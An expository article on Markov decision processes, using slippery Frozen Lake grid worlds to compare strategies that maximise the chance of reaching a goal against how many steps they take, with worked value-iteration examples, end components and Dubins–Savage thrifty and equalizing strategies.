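# Safest and quickest routes in slippery grid worlds: the chance of reaching a goal against the time it takes

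## Frozen Lake and the two ways to measure a strategy

Frozen Lake is a small computer game that researchers in planning and machine learning use as a test case. An agent has to cross a grid of ice from a start cell to a goal cell without falling into a hole. The agent picks a direction at each step, but because the ice is slippery, it sometimes slides off to one side. Two ways to measure a strategy are how often it gets the agent across and how many steps the crossing takes. A strategy with the best possible chance of reaching the goal can still be very slow.

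In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) compare two strategies on a 10-by-10 lake. Both reach the goal with the highest probability possible there, but one takes 33.85 steps on average when it succeeds and the other takes 345.34. They got the slower strategy from Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, by setting it to maximise only the chance of success. The difference was far larger on many of the random lakes they tried.

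The shortest path on this lake has 10 steps. The increase from 10 to about 34 steps comes from the slippery ice and from caution around the holes. The further increase from 34 to 345 has no benefit, since the agent's chance of success stays exactly the same.

### The rules of the game

According to HTW Dresden's *Dynamic Programming*, a set of university exercises, OpenAI developed Frozen Lake for its gym package, and the non-profit Farama Foundation now maintains it in a package called Gymnasium. The foundation's official documentation, *Frozen Lake*, gives two ready-made maps, where S is the start, F is frozen ice, H is a hole and G is the goal.

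```
4x4       8x8

SFFF      SFFFFFFF
FHFH      FFFFFFFF
FFFH      FFFHFFFF
HFFG      FFFFFHFF
          FFFHFFFF
          FHHFFFHF
          FHFFHFHF
          FFFHFFFG
```

Gymnasium numbers the cells row by row, starting from 0 in the top left corner. A cell's number is its row times the number of columns, plus its column, with rows and columns also counted from 0. On the small map, the start is cell 0, the goal is cell 15, and the holes are cells 5, 7, 11 and 12. On the large map, the goal is cell 63.

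The agent can choose to move left, down, right or up, but it may slip at a right angle to the direction it chose. By default, the chosen direction and the two sideways ones each have probability 1/3, so an agent that chooses left may go left, up or down. The success_rate setting changes the probability of moving in the chosen direction. If it is 3/4, each sideways slip has probability 1/8. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* date the setting to version 1.2.1, released in September 2025.

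If a move or slip would carry the agent off the grid, it stays where it is. *FrozenLake v1 DP demo*, a worked example in code, prints the probabilities for cell 14, just left of the goal on the bottom row. Pressing right there leads to the goal, to cell 10 above, or back to cell 14, with probability 1/3 each. In the start corner, pressing left keeps the agent in place with probability 2/3. Staying in place still counts as a step, as *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes for the 8x8 map.

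A game ends at the goal or in a hole. Gymnasium also cuts it off after 100 steps on the small map and 200 on the large one. By default, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward over many games is the share of games won. A win on step 8 scores the same as a win on step 98.

The 10-by-10 lake with the two strategies follows slightly different rules. It has walls as well as holes, and Busatto-Gaston and colleagues gave the intended direction a weight of 10 and each open sideways direction a weight of 1, normalized to add up to 1. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) uses the same weights on a lake of the same size. With open ice on both sides, the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 10/12, about 0.83, and slips each way with probability 1/12, although the caption to their picture of the lake gives 0.8 and 0.1. With either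 set of numbers, this ice is much less slippery than Gymnasium's default, where two moves in three go sideways. A sideways direction blocked by a wall gets no weight, so the robot never slips against a wall, whereas an agent in Gymnasium can slip against the edge of the grid and waste a step staying in place.

### States, actions and strategies

Both versions are examples of a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model for making a series of choices when chance has a say in the results. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and a rule $P$ for what happens next:

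$$P(s,a,s') = \text{the probability of moving to state } s' \text{ after taking action } a \text{ in state } s.$$

For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. On the small map the states are the 16 cells, and $P(14,\text{right},15)=1/3$. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the agent reached cell 14 has no effect on where it slides next.

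A *strategy* is a rule that picks an action at each point of a run. Many papers call it a "policy" or "scheduler". In the most general form, which Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use, a strategy $\sigma$ takes the whole history so far, $s_0a_0s_1a_1\dots s_t$, and returns a probability for each action, so its choices can be random and can depend on earlier steps. For example, "press right for the first ten steps and up from then on" depends on the number of steps taken so far.

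A *memoryless strategy* looks only at the present state. If it also avoids coin tosses, it is just a function from states to actions,

$$\sigma : S \to A,$$

and one could write it on the map as an arrow in every cell. The small map has 11 cells where the agent has a choice to make (16 less the four holes and the goal), and four arrows to choose from in each, which comes to $4^{11}$, or 4,194,304, memoryless strategies of this kind. Once somebody fixes a strategy, memoryless or not, no choices remain. Chance alone drives the run, and every question of the form "how likely is it that..." has a definite answer.

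### The chance of reaching the goal

Both measures of a strategy come from one quantity, the *hitting time*. This is the number of steps until the agent first stands on the goal:

$$T = \min\{t : s_t \text{ is the goal}\}, \qquad T = \infty \text{ if the agent never gets there.}$$

If the agent reaches the goal on its seventh step, the hitting time is $T=7$. If it falls into a hole, $T=\infty$. The chance of success from starting state $s$ under strategy $\sigma$ is the probability that $T$ is finite, $\mathbb{P}_{\sigma,s}(T<\infty)$. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) defines it the same way.

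A lake with three cells in a row is small enough to work out by hand. The hole is on the left, the start is in the middle and the goal is on the right, and the agent slips according to Gymnasium's default rules. An agent that always presses right reaches the goal with probability 1/3 at each step. Otherwise it slips up or down, bumps into the edge and stays put. It cannot slip left into the hole, so its chance of eventually reaching the goal is 1. An agent that always presses up moves left into the hole, moves right onto the goal or stays put, each with probability 1/3, so its chance of eventually reaching the goal is 1/2.

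The *best chance* from a state is the highest probability of success that any strategy achieves from there, with no limit on time:

$$V(s) = \max_{\sigma}\, \mathbb{P}_{\sigma,s}(T<\infty).$$

The best chance of reaching the goal from the middle of the three-cell lake is 1. On the standard 4x4 map, *FrozenLake v1 DP demo* computes a best chance of about 0.8235 from the start (the exact figure is 14/17). An agent that picks directions at random has a chance of about 0.014. Under the demo's best strategy, the agent can fall into a hole only from cell 6, which lies between two holes. Whichever direction it presses there, it falls in with probability at least 1/3. It could avoid cell 6 by pressing down in cell 10, but it would then slip into the hole at cell 11 with probability 1/3. Pressing left in cell 10 is less risky, because a slip upwards takes the agent to cell 6, from which it may still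 escape.

One can find these numbers without trying four million strategies. The best chance is 1 at the goal and 0 in a hole, and everywhere else it satisfies an equation that ties each cell to its neighbours:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

To choose an action, we average the best chances of reaching the goal from the cells each action may lead to, and pick the action with the highest average. In cell 14 that action is down, which leads to cell 13 (best chance 15/17), back to cell 14 (16/17) or to the goal (1). The average of the three is 16/17, which matches the best chance for cell 14.

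A common way to solve the equation is value iteration. The program starts with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side. After $k$ rounds, the number for each cell is the best chance of reaching the goal from there within $k$ steps. As $k$ grows, it approaches the best chance with no limit on steps. Teaching slides from PRISM, another program for analysing probabilistic models, give the example of a robot on a grid of six cells, where the number for the starting cell goes 0.4, 0.46, 0.484 and so on towards 0.5.

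That difference shows up in actual play. The demo ran its computed strategies for two batches of 100 games and won 77 and 70, while the best chance would suggest about 82. Some of the shortfall is luck, but the demo also counts a game as a loss if Gymnasium stops it at step 100, even if the agent is still safely on the ice.

A *dead end* is a state from which the goal is out of reach. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define it through the best chance:

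$$s \text{ is a dead end if } V(s)=0.$$

Every hole is a dead end. A patch of safe ice is also a dead end if holes and the edges of the grid cut it off from the goal. An agent there fails even if it walks around forever without falling in.

A *safest strategy* is one that has the best chance of reaching the goal from the start. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) cites the known result that a single memoryless strategy without coin tosses is safest from every starting state. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, note that the best chance is a single number even when several strategies attain it. On the 10-by-10 lake, the strategy that takes about 34 steps and the one that takes about 345 both attain it, and the definition of $V$ gives no reason to prefer either.

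### The time it takes when it succeeds

The obvious way to measure speed is to average the hitting time. This works well for the agent that always presses right on the three-cell lake. The agent has a one-in-three chance of finishing at each step, so it needs 3 steps on average.

For the agent that always presses up it fails. Half of its runs end in the hole, and in those runs $T=\infty$. Written out, the average is

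$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{k} k\cdot \mathbb{P}(T=k) \;+\; \infty\cdot \mathbb{P}(T=\infty),$$

and the last term swamps the rest as soon as $\mathbb{P}(T=\infty)$ is above zero. It makes no difference whether half the runs fail or one in a million. On the standard 4x4 map at least 3 runs in 17 fail on average under any strategy, so every strategy has an infinite expected number of steps, and a comparison on that measure ranks them all equal.

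Kolobov and colleagues use a climb of Mount Everest to illustrate the difficulty. If a climber assigns death an infinite cost and every plan carries some risk of death, every plan has infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot help the climber choose between them.

Researchers have usually kept the two measures apart. The PRISM slides list them as separate objectives, maximising the probability of reaching the goal and minimising the expected cost of reaching it. The second, called the stochastic shortest path problem, assumes that some strategy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Chang and Bansal stress that neither problem reduces to the other, since the first ignores path length and the second requires a guarantee of arrival that the first does not provide. The tools also separated the two. When Busatto-Gaston and colleagues wrote, Storm could minimise the expected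 cost of reaching a target only if the target could be reached with probability 1, which is often impossible on a lake with holes.

Their way out is to average over the successful runs only. This gives the *conditional expected steps*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,s}[\,T \mid T<\infty\,] = \sum_{k} k\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_{\sigma,s}(T=k)}{\mathbb{P}_{\sigma,s}(T<\infty)}.$$

The agent that always presses up reaches the goal at step 1 with probability 1/3, at step 2 with probability 1/9, at step 3 with probability 1/27, and so on. Multiplying each step number by its probability, adding the results, and dividing by the agent's chance of success, 1/2, gives 1.5 steps. For an agent that always presses left, which can only stay put or fall in, the measure is undefined because there are no successful runs to average. There are other ways to count failed runs, such as adding a fixed penalty for each, but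 the figures of 33.85 and 345.34 are both conditional expected steps.

The three-cell lake also shows why nobody should use conditional expected steps alone, since a strategy can score better on this measure because it fails. Pressing up takes an average of 1.5 steps when it succeeds and pressing right takes 3, so the reckless agent comes out twice as fast. But it loses half its runs, particularly those that would have lasted longest had it played safe, because the agent risks falling in at each further step it needs to reach the goal.

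This objection no longer applies when strategies have the same chance of success, because each average then covers the same share of runs. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore consider only the strategies with the best chance of success, and among those choose the one with the fewest conditional expected steps. On the three-cell lake, this rule picks the agent that presses right. On the 10-by-10 lake, it picks the strategy that takes 33.85 steps.

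## Why the safest moves on ice are slow

The shortest path across the standard 4x4 lake has six moves. According to the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, an agent that follows it on slippery ice falls into a hole in 96% of games. About a third of those falls happen from cell 1, which is not on the route. The agent slips into cell 1 on its first move, and the shortest path from there passes next to the hole at cell 5. The safest strategy wins 14 games in 17, but its wins take about 49 steps on average, and no other strategy with the same chance of winning is quicker. The equation for the best chance explains why these wins take so many steps.

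### The equation and its smallest solution

The equation fixes the goal at 1 and the holes at 0, and sets $V(s)$ in every other cell to the highest average that any action offers. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove by contradiction that no action's average can exceed $V(s)$. If some action in cell $s$ had a higher average, the agent could take it once and then follow a safest strategy from wherever it landed. Its chance of reaching the goal from $s$ would then be higher than $V(s)$, which is by definition the highest possible chance. $V(s)$ also cannot exceed the highest average, because every strategy begins with some action and afterwards can do no better than the best chances of the cells it lands on.

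The true chances therefore solve the equation, but other numbers may solve it too. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, trace this to cycles, which let an agent return to a state it has already left. For example, the equation holds across the top row of the 4x4 lake if all four cells have the value 1. An agent that presses Up there stays put or slides along the row, so the average over its three possible outcomes is 1. Filling in the rest of the map to match gives a solution in which the agent is certain to win from the start, although its true chance is 14/17. Each 1 in the top row depends only on 1s in the same row, and an agent that chose its moves by these values could press Up for ever without getting any closer to the goal.

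An *end component* is a set of states that the agent can stay inside forever, together with the actions that keep it there. According to *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025), the equation has only one solution if the model has no end components other than the goal and the holes, where the game ends. Otherwise, the right solution is the smallest one, as *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states.

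Value iteration starts with 0 everywhere except the goal, so its numbers begin at or below those of any solution. They stay there after every round, because each round takes the maximum of several averages, and lowering the numbers in those averages cannot raise the maximum. The numbers rise towards $V$, so $V$ is also at or below every other solution.

Starting from above, with estimates that are too high, is less reliable. If a program puts 1 in every cell except the holes, the top row of the 4x4 lake stays at 1 however long the program runs. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a method that runs the calculation from below and from above side by side, so the true chance lies between the two numbers. The two numbers converge if there are no end components, so a program can first shrink each end component to a single state, or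 treat it as a failure if it has no way out.

### The 4x4 lake by hand

The 4x4 lake is small enough to solve on paper. The left grid shows the best chance of reaching the goal from each cell, in seventeenths, and the right grid shows a safest move (L, D, R and U for left, down, right and up).

```
best chance (in 17ths)      safest move

14   14   14   14           L   U   U   U
14   hole  9   hole         L   -   L   -
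14   14   13   hole         U   D   L   -
hole 15   16   goal         -   R   D   -
```

Once the moves are fixed, the maximum drops out and each cell has a linear equation. The first group covers the top row and the cells down the left side:

$$\begin{aligned}
V_0&=\tfrac13(2V_0+V_4) & V_1&=\tfrac13(V_0+V_1+V_2)\\
V_2&=\tfrac13(V_1+V_2+V_3) & V_3&=\tfrac13(V_2+2V_3)\\
V_4&=\tfrac13(V_0+V_4+V_8) & V_8&=\tfrac13(V_4+V_8+V_9)
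\end{aligned}$$

The equation for cell 3 reduces to $V_3=V_2$. The one for cell 2 then gives $V_2=V_1$, and so on down to cell 9. All seven cells have the same value, $x$, because an agent making these moves can go from any of them to cell 9 without risk. The remaining equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
V_9&=\tfrac13(V_8+V_{10}+V_{13}) & V_{10}&=\tfrac13(V_6+V_9+V_{14})\\
V_6&=\tfrac13(0+V_2+V_{10}) & V_{13}&=\tfrac13(V_9+V_{13}+V_{14})\\
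V_{14}&=\tfrac13(V_{13}+V_{14}+1)
\end{aligned}$$

The 0 in the equation for cell 6 is the hole at cell 5. Solving the equations for cells 13 and 14 together gives $V_{13}=(1+2x)/3$ and $V_{14}=(2+x)/3$. From cell 9 it follows that $V_{10}=2x-V_{13}=(4x-1)/3$, and from cell 6 that $V_6=(7x-1)/9$. Putting all of this into the equation for cell 10 leaves one unknown:

$$4x-1 \;=\; x+\frac{7x-1}{9}+\frac{2+x}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 17x=14.$$

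The chance of winning from the start is therefore 14/17.

So far, these numbers are only the chances under one particular strategy. We can show that no strategy does better by comparing the moves in each cell. In cell 9, for example, pressing right averages $(13+0+15)/3$, or about 9.3 seventeenths, against 14 seventeenths for pressing down. No other move in any cell beats the one on the map, so these numbers solve the full equation, which takes the maximum over moves. The best chance is the smallest solution of that equation, so it can't be higher than these numbers, and it can't be lower because the strategy on the map achieves them.

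PyCubeAI's *Value iteration on FrozenLake-v0 (Python)* computes the same moves in 591 rounds, with left and right tied in cell 6. All four directions are equally safe in the start cell, but not equally quick.

The agent falls only on visits to cell 6, and a third of those visits end in a fall. It loses 3 games in 17, so it visits cell 6 an average of 9/17 times per game.

### Moving by slipping

Only two of the eleven moves on the map, down in cell 9 and right in cell 13, point towards the goal. Six push against the edge of the lake. In cells 8 and 10 the agent pushes back the way it came, and in cell 6 it pushes straight at a hole.

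The agent can slide sideways but never backwards, so it can be sure of avoiding a hole beside it only by pressing directly away from the hole. In cell 4 the hole is on the right, so the agent presses left, into the edge. It then stays where it is or slides up or down, each with probability 1/3, and only the slide down brings it closer to the goal.

Cell 6 has a hole on each side, so every move risks falling into at least one. If you press up or down, both sideways slips lead into holes, for a risk of 2/3. If you press left, the intended move leads into a hole but both slips are safe, so the risk is 1/3.

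The same thing happens in a textbook grid of three rows and four columns in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021). The grid has one good exit and one bad one, and the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. When the penalty per step is close to zero, the best strategy takes no risk. In the cell beside the bad exit, the robot pushes into a wall on the opposite side until it slips, which takes five steps on average, and half the time it slips the wrong way. In the corner cell above the bad exit, only one of the two slips gets the robot out, so leaving takes ten steps on average.

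### A random walk along the wall

An agent that pushes into a wall cannot control which way it slides, so it moves along the wall in a random walk. Suppose it starts in a corner, with Gymnasium's default slipperiness. On each step there, it slides out of the corner with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays put, so leaving takes 3 steps on average. In every later cell, it moves away from the corner, moves back toward it or stays put, with probability 1/3 each.

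Let $d_k$ be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from the $k$-th cell to the next one. It spends one step. Then it has either arrived, or stayed put and still needs $d_k$, or slid back and needs $d_{k-1}$ to return and another $d_k$ after that:

$$d_k = 1+\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac13\,d_k+\tfrac13\,(d_{k-1}+d_k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_k=d_{k-1}+3.$$

Since $d_1=3$, it follows that $d_k=3k$. Each new cell takes three steps longer than the one before, because the agent has more ground to lose when it slides back. The time to advance $n$ cells from the corner is the sum

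$$3+6+\dots+3n=\frac{3n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Three cells take 18 steps and seven take 84. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the time.

This accounts for much of the slowness on the 4x4 lake. The route from the start through cells 4 and 8 to cell 9 is a three-cell walk of this kind, so it takes 18 steps on average instead of the 3 it would take without slipping. The agent may also have to repeat the walk. If it strays into cell 6 and slips up to cell 2, it needs an average of 15 steps to return to the start and another 18 to reach cell 9 again. None of this waiting is dangerous, but it all counts towards the 49 steps.

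### A certain crossing of the 8x8 lake

The larger standard lake has ten holes, yet an agent can cross it without risk because its top row and right-hand column have none. The agent presses up until it drifts along the top row to the corner at cell 7, then presses right until it drifts down to the goal. No slip can take it off the map or towards a hole, and a random walk on a stretch this short reaches the far end with probability 1.

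Each side is seven cells long and takes 84 steps. In the corner the agent changes direction, and pressing right there cannot send it back along the top, so the second walk starts afresh. The whole crossing takes

$$84+84=168$$

steps on average, twelve times the shortest path of 14. Gymnasium's limit of 200 steps would cut some of these crossings off.

The 168 steps are an upper bound on the quickest safe time, because the agent can move along the top row faster. The second row has no holes either, so pressing right in the top row is safe. Doing so moves the agent forward with probability 1/3 and never back. If the agent slips down to the second row, it can press up until it returns. Away from the corners, it advances one column about every six steps this way, whereas the seventh column of the wall walk takes 21 steps.

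The right-hand column has no such shortcut. From its third cell (cell 23) downwards, pressing right is the only move that keeps the chance at 1. Near the bottom, this is because holes lie directly to the left of cells 47 and 55. Higher up, the danger is several moves away. If the agent pressed down in cell 39, it might slip left to cell 38, which has a hole below it. The only move there that avoids the hole is up, which might take the agent left to cell 37, which has a hole above it. From there it must press down and may land in cell 45, next to another hole. Pressing left to avoid that one may take it to cell 53, between two holes, where every move risks falling into a hole.

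Any strategy that is certain to succeed therefore needs at least $9+12+15+18+21=75$ steps on average to get through the last five cells of the column, compared with five steps on calm ice.

### Less slippery ice, longer waits

Better control makes the wall walk slower. If $q$ is the probability of slipping to each particular side, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2q}$$

steps for $n$ cells, which is the earlier formula when $q=1/3$. At the Farama Foundation's example success rate of 3/4, where $q=1/8$, the walk around the edge of the 8x8 lake takes 448 steps. With a success rate of 0.99 it takes 11,200.

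The agent can save time where open ice lets it walk normally, but in the last five cells of the right-hand column it still has to wait for slips. At a success rate of 0.99, those cells alone take at least 3,000 steps. On ice with no slips, the agent could walk to the goal in 14 steps. The jump comes from the objective, because a strategy with the best chance of reaching the goal has to rule out even the most unlikely slip into a hole. The rarer slips are, the longer the agent waits for one that helps it.

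The 10-by-10 lake of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues is a milder case. Its shortest path passes through a cell directly above a hole, and a robot that pressed right from that cell could slip down into the hole. In their quickest safest strategy, the robot instead presses up, comes back down, and presses up again until it slips to the right. With open ice on both sides, one press in twelve would slip that way, and any other press usually takes two steps, one up and one back. That makes roughly two dozen steps of waiting, close to the difference between the shortest path of 10 steps and the strategy's average of 33.85.

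How long the safest strategies take depends heavily on where the holes are. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues generated 100 lakes of this size with randomly placed walls and holes, and published the figures for ten of them. The table below shows six of those, with the average number of steps taken by the quickest of the safest strategies in the last column.

| Best chance | Shortest path | Quickest safest strategy |
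|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3 | 3.44 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 11.49 |
| 0.66 | 9 | 76.48 |
| 1.00 | 5 | 112.69 |
| 0.68 | 10 | 264.04 |
| 0.52 | 18 | 299.75 |

A crossing with a high chance of success can still be slow. On two of these lakes the robot can be certain of reaching the goal, but it needs about 3 steps on one and 113 on the other, although the shortest paths differ by only two steps. On the lake with a best chance of 0.91, the safest strategy takes hardly longer than the shortest path. The robot still loses about one game in eleven there, and waiting for helpful slips would not prevent these losses.

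## Strategies that keep the best chance but do not make progress

Waiting beside a hole for a helpful slip slows the agent but protects its chance of reaching the goal. The rest of the delay comes from ties. In many cells, several moves keep the same best chance, and a program that maximises only that chance may choose any of them, even one that doesn't lead towards the goal. A poor choice usually makes the crossing longer, but on the 4x4 lake, one poor choice in the start cell means the agent never crosses.

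### Moves that cost nothing

An action $a$ is *value-preserving* in state $s$ if the average best chance after it equals the best chance before it:

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

Every state has at least one such action, because $V(s)$ is the highest average that any action gives. Every other action has a lower average, and the agent cannot make up the loss later.

On the standard 4x4 lake, the agent has a choice in eleven cells, and nine of them have exactly one value-preserving move. In cell 1 that move is up, because each of the other three might drop the agent into the hole at cell 5. Cell 6 has two value-preserving moves, left and right. In the start cell all four moves are value-preserving, because the agent can only stay there or slide to cell 1 or cell 4, and all three cells have the same best chance, 14/17.

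That leaves $4\times 2=8$ memoryless strategies, out of 4,194,304, that make a value-preserving move in every cell. The choice in the start cell matters a great deal, but the choice in cell 6 has no effect, because left and right both lead to a hole, cell 2 or cell 10 with probability 1/3 each.

| Move in the start cell | Chance of winning | Average steps when it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 14/17 | 49 |
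| Down | 14/17 | 93 |
| Right | 14/17 | 93 |
| Up | 0 | none |

Pressing down or right nearly doubles the time because either move, unlike pressing left, may send the agent to cell 1. The only safe move there is up, and the agent takes 9 steps on average to get back to the start by pressing it.

If the agent always chooses up in the start cell, it never leaves the top row, because up is also the only value-preserving move in cells 1, 2 and 3. It therefore never falls into a hole or reaches the goal. No single move is a mistake, since the agent's best chance of reaching the goal is 14/17 before and after each one.

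The bad move in the start cell also lowers the chance of winning from other cells. With this strategy, an agent starting in cell 9 wins with probability 1/2 instead of 14/17, because it may drift back to the start or slip from cell 6 up to cell 2, and then it is stuck. Even from cell 14, next to the goal, its chance drops from 16/17 to 5/6.

### Sets of states with no way out

The top row, with up as the only move, is an end component. Precisely, an end component is a set $C$ of states, with a non-empty set $B(s)$ of actions for each state $s$ in $C$, such that:

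- no action in $B(s)$ can lead out of $C$;
- the agent can get from any state in $C$ to any other using only these actions.

Here $C$ is $\{0,1,2,3\}$ and $B(s)$ is $\{\text{up}\}$ for each of the four cells. If we treat a finished game as staying where it ended, the goal is an end component by itself, and so is each hole.

The best chance of reaching the goal is the same in every state of an end component, because the agent can get from any of these states to any other with certainty. Each action of the end component leads only to states inside it, so the average best chance after the action is the same as before, and the action is value-preserving. The best chances alone therefore don't show which actions could trap the agent.

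An agent that plays forever also has to settle in some end component. If it takes an action in a cell infinitely often, then with probability 1 each possible result of that action also happens infinitely often. So the moves it keeps making cannot lead outside the cells it keeps returning to. An agent that makes only value-preserving moves can therefore miss the best chance only by staying forever in an end component from which it could have reached the goal.

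A strategy is therefore safest exactly when it uses only value-preserving actions and is certain to leave every end component, other than the goal itself, from which the goal can still be reached. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that a safest strategy uses only value-preserving actions. Suppose a strategy sometimes takes an action that does not preserve value after some sequence of steps. Replacing everything it does from that point on with a safest strategy for the current state raises the chance of success in runs that begin with that sequence and changes nothing in the others, so the original strategy was not safest.

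The agent must eventually leave the trap, but it can do so at any time. It can press up on the top row for a million steps, then switch to the moves that win in 49 steps, and it will still win 14 games in 17. A finite delay of any length does not change its chance of winning, which drops to zero only if the agent delays forever.

The same happens without any counting of steps if the agent tosses a coin in the start cell. Suppose it presses left there with probability $\varepsilon$ and up otherwise. It then needs

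$$\frac{12}{\varepsilon}-9$$

steps on average to get from the start to cell 4 for the first time. With $\varepsilon=1$ that is 3 steps, and with $\varepsilon=1/1000$ it is 11,991. The chance of winning is 14/17 for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, so there is no limit to how slow a safest strategy can be.

### The same condition in gambling

We can write the two requirements as a kind of account. If an agent makes only value-preserving moves, the average of $V$ stays where it started however long the agent plays. After $t$ steps it consists of two parts:

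$$V(s_0)=\mathbb{P}(T\le t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t)\,;\,T>t\big].$$

The first part is the probability that the agent has already won. The second is its remaining chance of winning, averaged over all runs, where a run that has already won or fallen into a hole counts as 0. On the three-cell lake, if the agent always presses right, the first part is $1-(2/3)^t$ after $t$ steps and the second is $(2/3)^t$, which tends to 0. On the top row of the 4x4 lake, the first part stays at 0 and the second stays at 14/17.

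Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage found this condition while studying gambling and published it in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. They called a strategy *thrifty* if it never gives away any of the best chance, and *equalizing* if the part of that chance still outstanding goes to zero. A strategy is optimal if and only if it is both. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, recast their result in standard probability theory and extended it to more kinds of payoff. According to Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, the result holds "in great generality".

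Groenewegen (1981), in *Characterization of Optimal Strategies in Dynamic Games*, calls a strategy "conserving" if the player can expect no irrecoverable loss at any step, and extends the result to games with several players. Groenewegen finds the idea "so selfevident, that one cannot expect it to be new". The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) describe a thrifty strategy as one that makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes".

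A strategy can have either property without the other. Pressing up on the top row is thrifty but not equalizing. On the three-cell lake, where the hole is on one side and the goal on the other, pressing up is equalizing because every game soon ends, so no chance stays outstanding. It is not thrifty, because the first press lowers the average best chance from 1 to 2/3.

The gambling game red-and-black has thrifty strategies of every speed. *Goal problems in gambling theory* (Hill, 1999) describes a version in which a gambler stakes any whole-dollar amount up to the current fortune and either wins or loses that amount. Suppose the bets are fair, and the gambler has 500 dollars and wants 1,000. Fair bets cannot change the average fortune, so the best chance of reaching the goal is 1/2, and any stake that would not overshoot the goal is value-preserving.

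Staking all 500 dollars ends the game in one bet. Staking one dollar at a time also succeeds half the time, but it takes $500\times500=250{,}000$ bets on average, whether the gambler wins or loses. The rules also allow the gambler to stake nothing every time. A gambler who does this always has a best available chance of 1/2 but never gets the money. Hill gives an example of a strategy that "stagnates forever" in this way in some runs.

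The lake more closely matches the problem that Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros study in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009). The aim is to reach a target before hitting a hazard, as when an aircraft must reach its destination without a collision. They prove that a strategy is optimal for this problem if and only if it is thrifty and equalizing, and that thrifty strategies are those that make only value-preserving moves.

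Another of their theorems shows that the controller can simply pick the best-looking action in each state, provided that every strategy eventually reaches the target or the hazard. The top row of the 4x4 lake violates this condition, but some planning problems satisfy it. *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) gives the example of a simulated break-in to a computer network, where the attacker can try each exploit at most once. No situation can repeat, so the attacker cannot get stuck in a loop, and value-preserving actions are enough.

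### Avoiding a hazard is different

Value-preserving actions are also enough if the agent has no goal and only has to stay out of the holes. Here $V$ is the best chance of never entering a bad state. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that, in any MDP with a set of bad states, any strategy that preserves $V$ at every step achieves this best chance.

In the proof, a state is good if some strategy guarantees that the agent stays safe from there. From any state that is neither good nor bad, every strategy leaves open some short path to a bad state, so the agent ends up in a good or bad state with probability 1. Once it is in a good state, value-preserving moves keep it among the good states. It may circle among them forever, but this still counts as success because the agent only has to stay safe.

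On the 4x4 lake, the only good states are the goal and the four cells of the top row. In cell 4, for example, the agent would have to press left, which might take it down to cell 8, then to cell 9 and eventually to cell 6, between the two holes. In the start cell, up is therefore the hole-avoiding agent's only value-preserving move. An agent following this strategy never falls into a hole, but it never reaches the goal either.

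The difference matters when the agent has a second objective, such as collecting rewards. For avoiding holes, we can list the permitted moves in each cell and let the agent choose freely among them to pursue that objective. Researchers call a related technique shielding. No such list captures exactly the safest strategies for reaching a goal. On the 4x4 lake, a list that permits up in the start cell includes the strategy that never leaves the top row, while a list that forbids up excludes safest strategies that press up once or twice and then move on.

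### How a solver picks its moves

Programs such as Storm and PRISM have to deal with strategies that keep the best chance but make no progress whenever a user asks for a strategy as well as the best chance of reaching the goal. Kwiatkowska and Parker describe the calculation in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. The program first examines which states lead to which, and marks those where the best chance is exactly 0 or 1. It then computes the remaining chances, by value iteration or another method, and derives a strategy from the results.

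If the aim is to make an event as unlikely as possible, the program can take the best action in each state. Kwiatkowska and Parker write that maximum probabilities "require more care". As with the holes, this is because an agent that goes round in circles forever can avoid an event but never reaches a goal.

Without that care, the result can depend on the order in which the program lists the moves. Gymnasium's order is left, down, right, up. With the exact best chances for the 4x4 lake, a program that takes the first of several tied moves presses left in the start cell and wins in 49 steps on average, while one that takes the last presses up and never wins. Value iteration can hide this problem because, after a finite number of rounds, cells nearer the goal still have slightly higher values, which may break the tie correctly.

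A safe way to choose moves is to work backwards from the goal. The program starts with a set that contains only the goal. It then finds a cell outside the set with a value-preserving move that could lead into it, assigns that move to the cell, and adds the cell to the set. It repeats this until it has added every cell with a best chance above 0.

On the 4x4 lake, the program adds cell 14 to the set first, then cells 13 and 10, then 9 and 6, then 8, 4 and the start. Cells 1, 2 and 3 come last because their only value-preserving move keeps the agent in the top row, which it can leave only through the start cell. Cell 1 is therefore not yet in the set when the program picks a move for the start cell, so up does not qualify.

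The finished strategy has no trap, because from every cell the agent has some chance of following the chain of sets back to the goal. Each time it fails but is still on the ice, it gets another try, so the probability that it stays on the ice forever without reaching the goal is zero.

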